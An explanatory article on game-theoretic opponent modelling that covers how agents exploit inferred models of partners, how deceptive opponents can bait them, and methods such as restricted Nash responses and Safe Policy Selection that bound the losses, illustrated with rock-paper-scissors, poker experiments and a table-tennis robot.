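# Acting on inferred models of partners: safe exploitation and the risk of being misled

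## What does it mean to act on a model of a partner, and how can it go wrong?

A partner model is an agent's estimate of how another agent will act, learned by watching that agent behave. A partner here is any agent whose choices affect the outcome, whether friendly or hostile, such as a teammate, a rival bidder, or a negotiating program. "Opponent" fits only when the two sides' interests are strictly opposed. An agent exploits a model when it chooses a strategy because that strategy does well if the model is right. For example, a poker player might raise more often against someone who folds too much. The gain can be large because few partners play perfectly, but so can the loss if the model is wrong or the partner acted to mislead the agent.

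An agent that meets a stranger can estimate the stranger's strategy, for instance by counting how often it makes each move, or it can infer the stranger's type, meaning fixed private characteristics such as its payoffs, and predict the moves from those. Either way, the agent usually works in a loop. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes this loop, in which the agent starts with some model of the other player, plays the best reply to it, observes what the other player does, updates the model and replies again. The best-known version is fictitious play, which dates from 1951 and uses a tally of the other player's past moves as its model. If the other player in rock-paper-scissors has shown rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper, the tally is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and fictitious play treats those percentages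 as the fixed odds of the next move.

### Strategies, guarantees and kinds of game

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates most of the vocabulary. A win has a payoff of 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each available action, such as one third to each of the three moves. A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given partner strategy. The best response to someone who always plays rock is to play paper every time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Two players who both randomise evenly are in equilibrium because neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

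The *safety value* is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. If $u(s,a)$ is the player's expected payoff from strategy $s$ when the partner takes action $a$, the safety value is $\max_s \min_a u(s,a)$. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, which a player secures by choosing each move with equal probability. For two-player games with opposed interests, *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy's *exploitability* as the gap between the player's equilibrium payoff and what the strategy earns against an opponent who best-responds to it. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. Playing paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, which is the average loss per round against an opponent who always plays scissors.

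How useful these guarantees are depends on how far the players' interests align. In a *zero-sum* game, such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *common-payoff* game, all players receive the same amount, like two friends who each gain only if they turn up at the same café. Games in between are *mixed-motive*: interests partly overlap, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sorts learning algorithms by the same division. In a two-player zero-sum game, the safety value and the equilibrium payoff both equal the value of the game, so an equilibrium strategy is also a safe one. In other games, the two can differ. A friend who chooses between two cafés by tossing a coin has a half chance of a meeting whatever the other friend does, but they would meet every time if both settled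 on one café. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, note that outside zero-sum games the safety value may be lower than the payoff of every equilibrium.

Explaining the last term requires a game in which the players' interests are mixed, such as the following one from Shoham and his co-authors. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

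| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row player more than Up whichever column the other player picks. The column player's best response to Down is Left, so the equilibrium gives 2 to the row player and 1 to the column player. If the row player instead commits, visibly and irrevocably, to Up, the column player's best response becomes Right and the row player gets 3. The row player can do better still by committing to play Up with probability 1/3. Left and Right then both give the column player an average of 2/3, and if it chooses Right, the row player averages 11/3, or about 3.67. Playing Up slightly more often makes Right strictly better for the column player, at almost no loss to the row player. The row player's *Stackelberg value* is 11/3, the most it can get by committing to a fixed, known mixed strategy to which the other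 player best-responds. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) uses this value as the natural benchmark for a player who faces a learner, because a learner that studies its partner long enough and responds well behaves much like a player who has been told the partner's commitment.

### One model, right and wrong

Suppose an agent has watched an opponent at rock-paper-scissors and concluded that it plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, rock averages 0 against this mixture because its wins over scissors cancel its losses to paper. Scissors averages −0.25. Paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.25, so the best response is always to play paper. Choosing each move at random with equal probability would average 0 against any opponent.

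Paper's average payoff equals the opponent's share of rock minus its share of scissors, so the agent comes out ahead even with a poor estimate, provided the opponent really does play rock more often than scissors. But if the opponent plays scissors every time, the agent loses 1 a round, four times its expected gain of 0.25. An agent that puts probability $q$ on facing such a player, and otherwise trusts its model, expects $0.25(1-q) - q$ from paper, which is positive only while $q$ is below 20%. The best-response calculation itself does not limit this loss. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) makes the same criticism of learning-based opponent modelling in general, that the agent's exposure is whatever its model implies. Intermediate strategies give up part of the gain to cap the loss.

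The reason to risk acting on a model is that randomising evenly in rock-paper-scissors, though it avoids the risk, earns exactly 0 in expectation against any opponent. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, re-ran a programming competition in this game with 24 programs that modelled their opponents and one that randomised evenly. Each program played 1,000 games against every other, and the researchers averaged the results over fifty such tournaments. Although no program could beat the randomiser in expectation, it came 20th out of 25. The programs above it had taken points from the weaker modellers, which it could not do. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, motivate their own algorithm with a more extreme example from poker. Against an opponent who always folds, always raising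 far outperforms any equilibrium strategy, because an equilibrium player will sometimes fold a bad hand.

### Honest error

A model can be wrong without doing harm. Damer and Gini imagine a player who mixes its moves in fixed proportions but uses the digits of π as its source of randomness, so every move is predictable in principle. An agent that treats this player as random has the wrong model, but keeping that model is still reasonable and effective, because no one can search through all the fixed sequences a player might be following.

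Other errors cost money, and the simplest comes from having too little data. Suppose an opponent plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. In about one match in eleven, its first four moves will include two rocks, one paper and one scissors, which are exactly the proportions of the model above. An agent that trusts this tally and switches to paper will lose 0.25 a round. After 400 rounds, a tally that misleading is so unlikely that the agent can ignore the possibility, and fictitious play will have found the best response, rock. Some learning algorithms provably succeed in this way. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) presents one that learns a best response to any opponent whose strategy stays fixed.

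An agent may also start from the wrong set of candidate strategies. In Bayesian learning, the agent spreads its belief over possible strategies and updates by the rules of probability. Shoham and his co-authors illustrate this with a learner that gives a 50% chance to an opponent who randomises evenly between rock, paper and scissors. It divides the rest among opponents who play rock two, three, four or more times in a row and then randomise. If the opponent in fact plays paper every time, the first paper rules out all the rock-players and raises belief in even randomisation to 100%. It stays there even after a thousand papers in a row, because "always paper" was never a candidate. Had the learner given "always paper" 1% of its initial belief and scaled down the rest, five papers would have raised that candidate above 80%. McCracken and Bowling regard such gaps as unavoidable in general.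 A partner that is itself building models may be more complex than anything in the agent's set, and a perfect model of a perfect modeller would have to contain a model of the agent, which would contain a model of the partner, and so on without end.

A model can also become outdated when the partner changes. Suppose an opponent plays rock for 100 rounds and then switches permanently to scissors. Fictitious play, which counts all past moves, keeps playing paper and loses the next fifty rounds before it adapts. An agent that counts only the last twenty moves adapts after seven losses, but its estimate is noisier because twenty moves are a small sample.

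More data, or better use of it, fixes all of these errors. A larger sample shrinks the sampling error. A long run of papers would be so improbable if the partner were choosing evenly at random that an agent willing to question its list of candidates would notice something was wrong. Recent moves reveal a change that older ones hide. These remedies work because the partner would have played the same moves whatever the agent concluded from them.

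### Manipulation

Without that independence, an opponent can deliberately mislead the exploiter. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe an opponent who plays a certain strategy for several rounds to trick the exploiter, then exploits the exploiter in turn. Sandholm had stated the problem in 2007, and Ge and colleagues gave it its current name, "being taught and exploited". They distinguish it from modelling error, which they attribute to limited data or a variable opponent, and point out that methods robust to an inaccurate model can still be vulnerable to a deceptive adversary.

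The simplest way to mislead an agent that models its opponent is to bait it, though baiting can lose more points than it wins back. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each for 100 rounds, then switches to scissors. Before the switch, it loses up to 25 points to an agent that plays paper. If that agent uses fictitious play, it keeps playing paper for about thirteen rounds after the switch, so at equal stakes the opponent wins back only about half of what it lost. To come out ahead, the opponent needs the later rounds to have higher stakes. At triple stakes, it wins 39 points in those thirteen rounds and can then keep its net gain by randomising evenly.

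A cleverer opponent can exploit fictitious play without bait. Fictitious play is deterministic apart from ties, so anyone who knows the rule and has seen the same moves can predict its next move. McCracken and Bowling raise this possibility, and Damer and Gini mention published work on finding sequences that fictitious play models as fixed odds but that earn more than those odds would. In rock-paper-scissors, if the agent breaks ties by playing rock, the opponent only has to repeat paper, rock, scissors. With an empty tally the agent plays rock and loses to paper. The tally now shows one paper, so the agent plays scissors and loses to rock. With one paper and one rock on the tally, its best response is paper, which loses to scissors. The counts are then level again, so the cycle repeats and the agent loses every round. Breaking ties at random would only cut the loss to an average of two thirds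 of a point a round.

The tally in this example is accurate, since the opponent plays each move exactly a third of the time over any number of complete cycles. The agent's mistake is to assume that the order of moves carries no information, which more counting cannot test. A model that included the previous move would quickly pick up the pattern, but an opponent who knew this could plan around it. McCracken and Bowling grant that randomised play and more elaborate reasoning reduce the risk of being exploited. They do not think these eliminate it, because a well-informed opponent can target any departure from a safe strategy.

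More data may not protect an agent from being misled, even if the correct model of its opponent is among those it considers. Suppose the agent gives 90% to an opponent who has the 50-25-25 habit and 10% to a mimic, who will copy that habit until one high-stakes round and then play scissors. Every move before that round is equally likely under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those likelihoods, which is 1 each time, so the odds stay at nine to one however many rounds are played before the high-stakes one. Only the move in that round gives evidence about which opponent the agent faces, and if it faces the mimic, the evidence comes too late to prevent the loss. How much a partner can gain by pretending to be another type, and how much it must give up to keep pretending, varies a good deal from game to game.

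Manipulation does not always require a false belief, as the table of Up and Down shows. If the row player plays Up a third of the time, a column player who keeps a tally will learn a correct model and best respond to it. It will earn 2/3 a round, less than its equilibrium 1, while the row player will earn far more than its equilibrium 2. If the row player always plays Up instead, the column player gets 2 and both are better off than in equilibrium. Shoham and his co-authors concluded that in a setting with several agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching". Against some learning rules, a patient teacher can earn even more than its Stackelberg value. The relevant measure there is a form of regret, the amount a learner could have gained by acting differently.

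The danger comes from the partner's choice of what to show, so the partner's incentives matter as much as the agent's sample size. Damer and Gini observe that prediction faults are less serious in more cooperative games, because the partner has less motive to deceive. When payoffs are fully common, a partner that misleads the agent at the expense of the joint result hurts itself equally, so the main remaining risk is honest error. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) builds incentives into its goal. It counts an algorithm as non-exploitable if the opponent has no incentive to use a strategy that holds the agent to no more than a "fair" payoff, a condition that doesn't refer to the accuracy of the agent's estimate. The paper's algorithm meets this condition by punishing signs of exploitation.

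## How can an agent limit its loss if the model is wrong?

An agent often can't tell whether its model is wrong, but it can decide beforehand how much it may lose if it is. The idea comes from statistics. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, Hodges and Lehmann (1952) considered how to use a guess about the state of the world based on past experience. They proposed setting a limit on how much worse a procedure's worst case can be than the best achievable worst case, then choosing the procedure within that limit that does best on average if the guess is right. In a game, the guess is the partner model and the best achievable worst case is the safety value.

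The methods in this section apply this idea to a single play of a two-player zero-sum game. They take the model as given and change only the reply to it.

### A budget for losses

McCracken and Bowling call a strategy *ε-safe* if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the safety value, whatever the opponent does. An ε-safe best response is the strategy in that set that earns most against the model. If $m(a)$ is the probability that the model gives to the opponent's action $a$, and $v$ is the safety value, the agent solves

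$$\max_{s}\ \sum_a m(a)\,u(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u(s,a)\ge v-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every action } a,$$

where $s$ ranges over the agent's mixed strategies. The constraints cover only the opponent's single actions, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its parts. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in the agent's probabilities, so this is a linear programme, a standard problem that ordinary software solves exactly.

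Suppose again that the agent models its rock-paper-scissors opponent as playing rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. If the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$, its expected payoff against the model is $(x_P-x_S)/4$. Its payoff is $x_S-x_R$ against an opponent who always plays paper and $x_R-x_P$ against one who always plays scissors. To limit its expected loss to ε, the agent must keep both of these at or above −ε. Adding the two constraints gives $x_P-x_S\le 2\varepsilon$, so its expected payoff against the model cannot exceed ε/2. The agent reaches that limit by playing rock with probability 1/3, paper with 1/3 + ε and scissors with 1/3 − ε.

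This works until ε is 1/3, when the agent no longer plays scissors at all. It then plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and gains 1/6, two thirds of the full 0.25. To play paper more often, it has to give up rock, which does better than scissors against this model. The gain beyond this point is (1 + ε)/8, so extra risk adds only a quarter as much gain as before.

A cruder hedge is to toss a biased coin to choose between the full best response and the equilibrium strategy. If the agent plays paper with probability ε and otherwise randomises evenly among all three moves, its worst-case loss is also ε, but its gain is only ε/4.

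| Worst-case loss per round (ε) | Gain from ε-safe best response | Gain from coin-toss mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.67 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The mixture does worse because it takes probability equally from rock and scissors, although scissors is the move that loses to this opponent. It also leaves part of its budget unused, because it loses ε to an opponent who always plays scissors but breaks even against one who always plays paper. The ε-safe best response loses ε to both and in return wins 2ε from an opponent who always plays rock.

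In McCracken and Bowling's tournament experiments, each modelling program recommended a move rather than providing a full model, so their linear programme maximised the probability of the recommended move within the loss limit. If the recommendation is paper, this gives exactly the strategies above. However, the limit applies to each round, so an opponent who has worked out the agent's strategy can win ε every round. At ε = 1/3, the agent would lose 333 points over 1,000 rounds, which is why McCracken and Bowling let ε vary over the match.

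### Restricted Nash responses

The linear programme has a constraint for every action of the opponent. In poker, an "action" is a complete plan for every hand and every sequence of bets, and there are far too many such plans to list. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, avoided listing them by building uncertainty about the model into the game. Their example is a new version of a familiar poker program, which might play 75% of hands as the old version would and the other 25% with some unknown change.

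The construction adds a chance move before the game, and only the opponent sees its result. With probability $p$, the opponent must follow the model for the whole game. Otherwise it may play however it likes. The agent doesn't know which case it is in, so it needs one strategy for both. The agent's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. At $p=0$ this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

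Since the free opponent will do as much damage as it can, the agent is in effect maximising

$$p\,u(s,m)+(1-p)\min_a u(s,a).$$

If a strategy gains $g$ over the value of the game, $v$, against the model and has exploitability $e$, this expression equals $v+pg-(1-p)e$, so each unit of exploitability lowers it by $1-p$.

Every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response for some ε. Suppose a restricted Nash response has exploitability $e$, and another strategy is no more exploitable but gains more against the model. The other strategy would do better in the part of the modified game where the opponent follows the model, and its guarantee in the other part would be at least as good. It would then score higher in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response already has the highest score. So no strategy with exploitability of at most $e$ gains more against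 the model than the restricted Nash response. Johanson and colleagues proved this for every $p$ above zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, the agent's strategy changes at only two values of $p$. Below 2/3, it randomises evenly. Between 2/3 and 8/9, it plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, the strategy that risks 1/3. Above 8/9, it always plays paper. At each threshold, the additional risk becomes worth taking. Without the intermediate strategy, the only threshold would be the 80% worked out earlier.

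At $p=0.75$, the free opponent departs from the ordinary equilibrium strategy and never plays rock. It plays scissors with probability 7/12 and paper with probability 5/12, so the agent averages 1/24 whether it plays rock or paper. An agent that expected the free opponent to randomise evenly would respond only to the model's excess of rock, so it would play paper every time and risk losing a full point. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) make the general point in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that the free opponent knows the agent is trying to exploit the model, so a best response to a blend of the model and an equilibrium strategy is not enough.

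They also use noughts and crosses to show that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risk. Suppose two openings are both optimal against perfect play, but this particular opponent makes a mistake after one of them. The agent will prefer that opening for any $p$ above zero. If a move beats the modelled opponent but loses to a perfect one, and wins and losses are of equal size, the agent will choose it over a sure draw only when $p$ is above 0.5. Rock-paper-scissors has only one safe strategy, so any exploitation there involves risk.

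The value of $p$ also limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy would score at least $v$ in the modified game, so the restricted Nash response must too, which means $e\le pg/(1-p)$. At $p=0.75$, the agent risks at most three times what it gains against the model. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) lists this link between risk and gain, along with the better trade-off, as an advantage over mixing a best response with an equilibrium strategy.

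### The poker experiments

Johanson and his co-authors tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $9\times10^{17}$ game states. They computed strategies in a simplified version with about $6\times10^9$ states, which treats similar hands as identical, and then played them in the full game. They modeled each of seven existing programs from a record of its play, typically five million hands long. For each model, they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing $p$ so that the restricted Nash response's exploitability was close to 100 units. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 units.

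Each response then played all seven programs and an eighth that was close to equilibrium. The table gives winnings in these units. The "others" columns average each response's winnings against the seven programs it was not built for, so they show how it performs when the model is wrong.

| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium player against it | Best response against it | Best response against others | Restricted Nash response against it | Restricted Nash response against others |
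|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |

The best responses lost on average against programs they were not built for. The best response to A60 was the most extreme case, making a huge profit against A60 but losing heavily to the other programs. The restricted Nash response to A60 gave up almost three quarters of that profit, but it still won six times as much as the near-equilibrium player and about broke even against the other programs.

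When the model was wrong, every restricted Nash response still averaged less than the near-equilibrium player, which averaged between 46 and 62 against the same sets of other programs. The shortfall ranged from 2 units for S1239 to 47 for A80. It was smallest for the three S programs, which were themselves close to equilibrium, and largest for A60 and A80, whose weaknesses were extreme and peculiar to them.

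The researchers also tested the more realistic case of an unfamiliar opponent. In matches of 1,000 hands, a program chose among four responses according to its winnings. When choosing among best responses, the program beat the near-equilibrium player's average against the four modelled opponents, but only because it won so much from A80. When choosing among restricted Nash responses, it also won more than the near-equilibrium player against two competition programs that nobody had modelled.

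How much an agent can gain at a small risk depends heavily on the opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* measured this trade-off with exact models in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers use for testing. Against an opponent who called far too often, a restricted response at $p=0.5$ achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent who strayed only slightly from equilibrium, almost no gain was available at low risk. The full best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison, so exploiting a small weakness doesn't necessarily carry a small risk.

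Later work has reduced the computation these strategies require. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, replaced full passes through the game with random samples of it and found that their sampling version learned faster in small games.

### Trusting some parts of the model more than others

Using a single $p$ assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. But a program that has watched a million poker hands has seen the first bet in all of them, while it has never seen some situations that arise late in a hand. For those situations it has to assume a default, such as "the opponent calls", which may be very different from what the opponent would do.

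*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested restricted Nash responses against an over-aggressive poker program, from which a perfect response could win at most 28 units. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising $p$ made the response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real program, until it did worse than an equilibrium strategy. Even with a million games, raising $p$ too high improved results against the model but worsened them against the program itself. Records of the program playing against itself were useless for building the model because they left out every situation it tended to avoid. Games against an opponent that never folded produced better models.

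These failures don't contradict the theorem. It ranks strategies by how much they gain against the model, and that ranking is of little use if the model describes the opponent poorly.

Their alternative, the *data-biased response*, sets the trust separately at each decision point. If $I$ stands for what the opponent knows when it has to act, the modified game makes it choose action $a$ with probability

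$$c(I)\,m(I,a)+\bigl(1-c(I)\bigr)\,f(I,a),$$

where $m$ is the model, $f$ is the opponent's free choice and $c(I)$ is the trust in the model at that point. The agent's half of an equilibrium of this game is the data-biased response. At points without any observations $c(I)$ is zero, so the agent prepares for the worst there and needs no default.

Johanson and Bowling compared several rules for setting $c$. Giving the model full trust after a single observation still produced strategies that fitted it too closely. Rules that required ten observations, or let trust grow gradually, avoided this even when they allowed trust to reach 100%. A rule that raised trust steadily over the first ten observations also produced useful strategies from records of self-play. With only 100 or 1,000 games, this rule gained very little, but it added very little risk if the maximum trust was below 100%.

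One of the gradual rules sets $c=n/(s+n)$ after $n$ observations, up to the chosen maximum. The constant $s$ is the greatest weight the agent's initial beliefs might carry, measured in observations. Johanson and Bowling proved that, when the maximum is 100%, the resulting strategy has the highest guaranteed payoff across all initial beliefs of strength up to $s$ (of a standard kind, independent at each decision point). An agent that considered only one initial belief would best-respond to its updated estimate, while one that allowed every possible belief would play an equilibrium strategy.

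Rock-paper-scissors has only one decision point, so the data-biased response is a restricted Nash response whose $p$ grows with the data. If the tally stays at 50-25-25, the agent stops randomising evenly after $2s$ rounds and always plays paper after $8s$. With $s=1$, the value in the poker experiments, it switches to playing only paper after just over eight rounds, when such a tally could easily be chance. With $s=100$, it does so after just over 800 rounds.

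Setting trust in the model separately at each decision point also limits the loss far better than tossing a coin between two complete strategies. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* compared the two approaches in Leduc hold'em, using the same modelling method and a weight of 0.5 for both. The coin-toss mixture gained 0.227 chips a hand and the restricted response 0.193, but the mixture's most exploitable strategy could lose 2.04 chips a hand, compared with 0.143 for the restricted response.

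### A set of plausible opponents

The methods so far start from one estimate and guard against everything else. Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, instead keep every opponent strategy that is reasonably consistent with the data, and choose the reply with the best worst case over that set. After $N$ observations of an opponent with $k$ actions, the set contains each strategy $m$ for which

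$$\sum_a \hat m(a)\ln\frac{\hat m(a)}{m(a)}\ \le\ \frac{(k-1)\ln(N+1)-\ln\delta}{N}.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the tally, and the left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the opponent's strategy stays fixed, the set contains it with probability at least $1-\delta$, and when it does, the agent's expected payoff is at least the safety value. As the data accumulate, the set shrinks towards the tally and the reply approaches a best response.

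This makes the agent slow to exploit its opponent. Suppose the tally in rock-paper-scissors stays at 50-25-25 and δ is 5%. An opponent who randomises evenly remains in the set until about round 240. No strategy can beat that opponent, so until then the agent can guarantee itself no more than zero and keeps randomising evenly. The unlucky four-move sample that makes fictitious play switch immediately to paper doesn't change how this agent plays.

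To cope with opponents who change, the algorithm compares recent moves with earlier ones. If a statistical test shows a difference, the algorithm discards the old data and returns to the safe strategy.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a table-tennis robot, which has to take a forehand, backhand or middle position before a human serves. From 600 recorded serves, they estimated how often each position would allow a successful return. The forehand position succeeds 65% of the time against serves to the right but only 6% against serves to the left. The safe strategy is to take the middle position 79% of the time and the forehand position otherwise, which ensures a success rate of about 46% wherever the ball goes.

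Three volunteers each served more than 100 balls, and the robot's planning software determined which positions could have returned each one. The first volunteer served about equally to all three regions. Always taking the middle position was best, and the algorithm soon learned to do so. The second favoured the right, and the algorithm moved gradually from the safe strategy to the forehand position. The third deliberately switched from the middle and right to the middle and left after about 85 serves. The algorithm detected the change after about 100, reset, and finished with a better average than either fixed position or a version that did not test for changes. Three servers are a small sample, and only one tried to mislead the robot, switching once while the stakes stayed constant.

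### What the settings assume

Literally, $p$ is the probability that the opponent follows the model exactly, and $1-p$ is the probability that the opponent knows the agent's reasoning and does the greatest possible harm. Few real opponents fit either description, so it is more natural to treat $p$ as setting the minimum gain the agent requires for taking a risk. The agent accepts an extra unit of worst-case loss only if it brings at least $(1-p)/p$ units of extra gain against the model. At $p=0.75$ that minimum is a third of a unit. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent therefore takes the first stretch of risk, which gains half a unit per unit of worst-case loss, but not the second, which gains an eighth.

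A designer sets ε by choosing the largest acceptable loss per round, without having to state a probability that the model is right. But whether to risk that loss still depends on how much the designer trusts the model. In the example, assuming the worst case whenever the model is wrong, using any ε up to 1/3 improves the agent's average result only if the model is right at least two thirds of the time.

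Choosing $p$ doesn't fix ε in advance either. In one test in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, the worst-case loss was 0.143 chips a hand at $p=0.5$ and 0.248 at $p=0.7$, against a target of 0.15. A designer with a strict limit on losses has to measure the exploitability of the finished strategy, as the paper's algorithm does before each change of strategy. For games where the players' interests partly coincide, Damer and Gini set confidence in the prediction and tolerance for risk separately. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted Nash response to such games and to more than two players.

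The choice matters most against an opponent who may be feigning, such as the mimic to which the agent gave a 10% chance. With $p=0.9$, the agent plays paper every time and loses the whole stake in the mimic's high-stakes round. With ε at 1/3, it loses a third of the stake on average. Rules that raise trust as data accumulate are even more vulnerable, since a mimic can build that trust by keeping up the habit for long enough. Wang's guarantee doesn't cover this case because the mimic's strategy changes, and the test for changes can detect this only after the high-stakes round. The limit set by ε holds against any opponent, including the mimic, because the constraints that enforce it don't use the model.

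## Can exploitation be free of risk over a whole match?

With a fixed ε, small losses can add up over a long match, but the agent can change ε during play. If it risks only what it has already gained, a failed attempt at exploitation returns it to where it would have been without those gains.

### Safe Policy Selection

McCracken and Bowling built this idea into an algorithm called Safe Policy Selection. In round $t$, the agent plays the $\varepsilon_t$-safe best response $s_t$ to its model, sees the opponent's action $a_t$, and sets the next limit to

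$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+f(t+1)+u(s_t,a_t)-v.$$

The difference $u(s_t,a_t)-v$ is how much better or worse the agent's mixed strategy did against action $a_t$ than the safety value, and it raises or lowers the limit accordingly. The term $f$ is an allowance added every round regardless of the result, starting with $\varepsilon_1=f(1)$. It must be positive, and its average over the match must shrink towards zero. McCracken and Bowling used $f(t)=\beta/t$, where $\beta$ is the largest possible loss in one round relative to the safety value. In rock-paper-scissors, $\beta$ is 1.

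The agent's expected loss in a round is at most $\varepsilon_t$, so the limit never falls below the newest allowance. The total expected loss therefore can't exceed the sum of the allowances. In rock-paper-scissors, that sum is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, while a limit fixed at 1/3 would allow an expected loss of 333.

However, the sum keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero, and the theorem guarantees the safety value only for the average payoff as the number of rounds goes to infinity. In a match of ten rounds, the agent could lose 2.9 points, or 0.29 a round. Without the allowance, the agent would avoid this loss but could never exploit its opponent in rock-paper-scissors. Playing the three moves with equal probability earns an average of exactly 0 against every move, so a limit that started at zero would stay there.

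In practice, the insurance was cheap. McCracken and Bowling gave the algorithm to each of the 24 modelling programs in their tournament in turn. Fifteen scored significantly higher, and none scored significantly lower. The weakest went from −19,674 points to 101, while the strongest barely changed. A mid-table program called RussRocker4 had been losing 519 points a match to the strongest one. With Safe Policy Selection, it lost 14, and it still won as much as before from the weak programs. (The 7.5-point bound applies to expected payoffs, so bad luck can take an actual score below it.)

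They also tried Hedge, a learning algorithm that shifts probability towards whichever option has scored better. The options here were the program's recommended move and a move chosen evenly at random. Hedge helped the weak programs too, but it significantly lowered the scores of five strong ones. It can only mix its two options, like the biased coin in the single-round case, whereas Safe Policy Selection can use any strategy within the limit.

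An agent that plays cautiously may also cause its opponent to play differently. One program had won 803 points a match against the weakest competitor, but won only 279 once it used Safe Policy Selection. McCracken and Bowling note that even a slight change in the agent's behaviour can lead an adaptive opponent to change its style of play.

### What counts as a gift

An agent can exploit its opponent with no allowance, but only if the opponent can make a particular kind of mistake. The agent's expected total then never falls below the value of the game, however short the match. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that this was impossible, then overturned their conjecture in *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012), which they developed further in a journal version of the same title (2015).

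They call an opponent's strategy $\tau$ a *gift* if the agent has some equilibrium strategy $s^*$ to which $\tau$ is not a best response. In a zero-sum game, a best response to $s^*$ holds the agent to exactly $v$, so the condition is the same as

$$u(s^*,\tau)>v.$$

The agent receives the excess without risk and can then gamble it on exploiting the opponent. Safe exploitation is possible only in games where strategies that give such gifts exist. A poker opponent who always folds is giving gifts, and so is a noughts-and-crosses player who makes a mistake after one of two equally good openings.

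Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because its only equilibrium strategy is to randomise evenly, and every opponent strategy, even always playing rock, earns 0 against that. If the agent departs from even randomisation, an opponent who knows its strategy can randomise evenly until the departure, play the best reply to it, and then randomise evenly for the rest of the match. The agent's expected total is then below zero, because it has no earlier expected gains to offset the loss.

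This means that a player can have an obvious weakness and still give nothing away. An action can't be a gift if any of the opponent's equilibrium strategies plays it with positive probability. Against $s^*$, such a strategy gives the agent exactly $v$ on average, and no single action gives the agent less than $v$, so every action in the mixture must give exactly $v$. An opponent that plays these actions in the wrong proportions therefore gives no gift. To give one, it has to play an action that no equilibrium strategy uses.

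In games without gifts, exploitation always carries risk. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates this risk for a single round of matching pennies, in which one player wins a point if two coins show the same side and loses a point otherwise. If the agent plays the best response to its belief with probability λ and otherwise randomises evenly, it wins λ points on average against an opponent who always shows the expected side, and loses λ on average against one who always shows the other. No strategy can improve one of these results without worsening the other. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) presents a learner for repeated play that accepts some such risk. The learner combines equilibrium play with no-regret learning, which aims to do nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. The paper proves that this learner can exploit weak play when its equilibrium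 strategy uses every action, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Risking what has been won in expectation

Ganzfried and Sandholm's most flexible algorithm, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, resembles Safe Policy Selection without the allowance. The agent keeps a balance $k$, which starts at zero. Each round, it plays the $k$-safe best response to its model, then adds $u(s_t,a_t)-v$ to $k$. Since $k$ can't fall by more than its current value in any round, it never becomes negative. The final balance is the sum of these differences, so the agent's expected total is at least $v$ times the number of rounds, for a match of any length.

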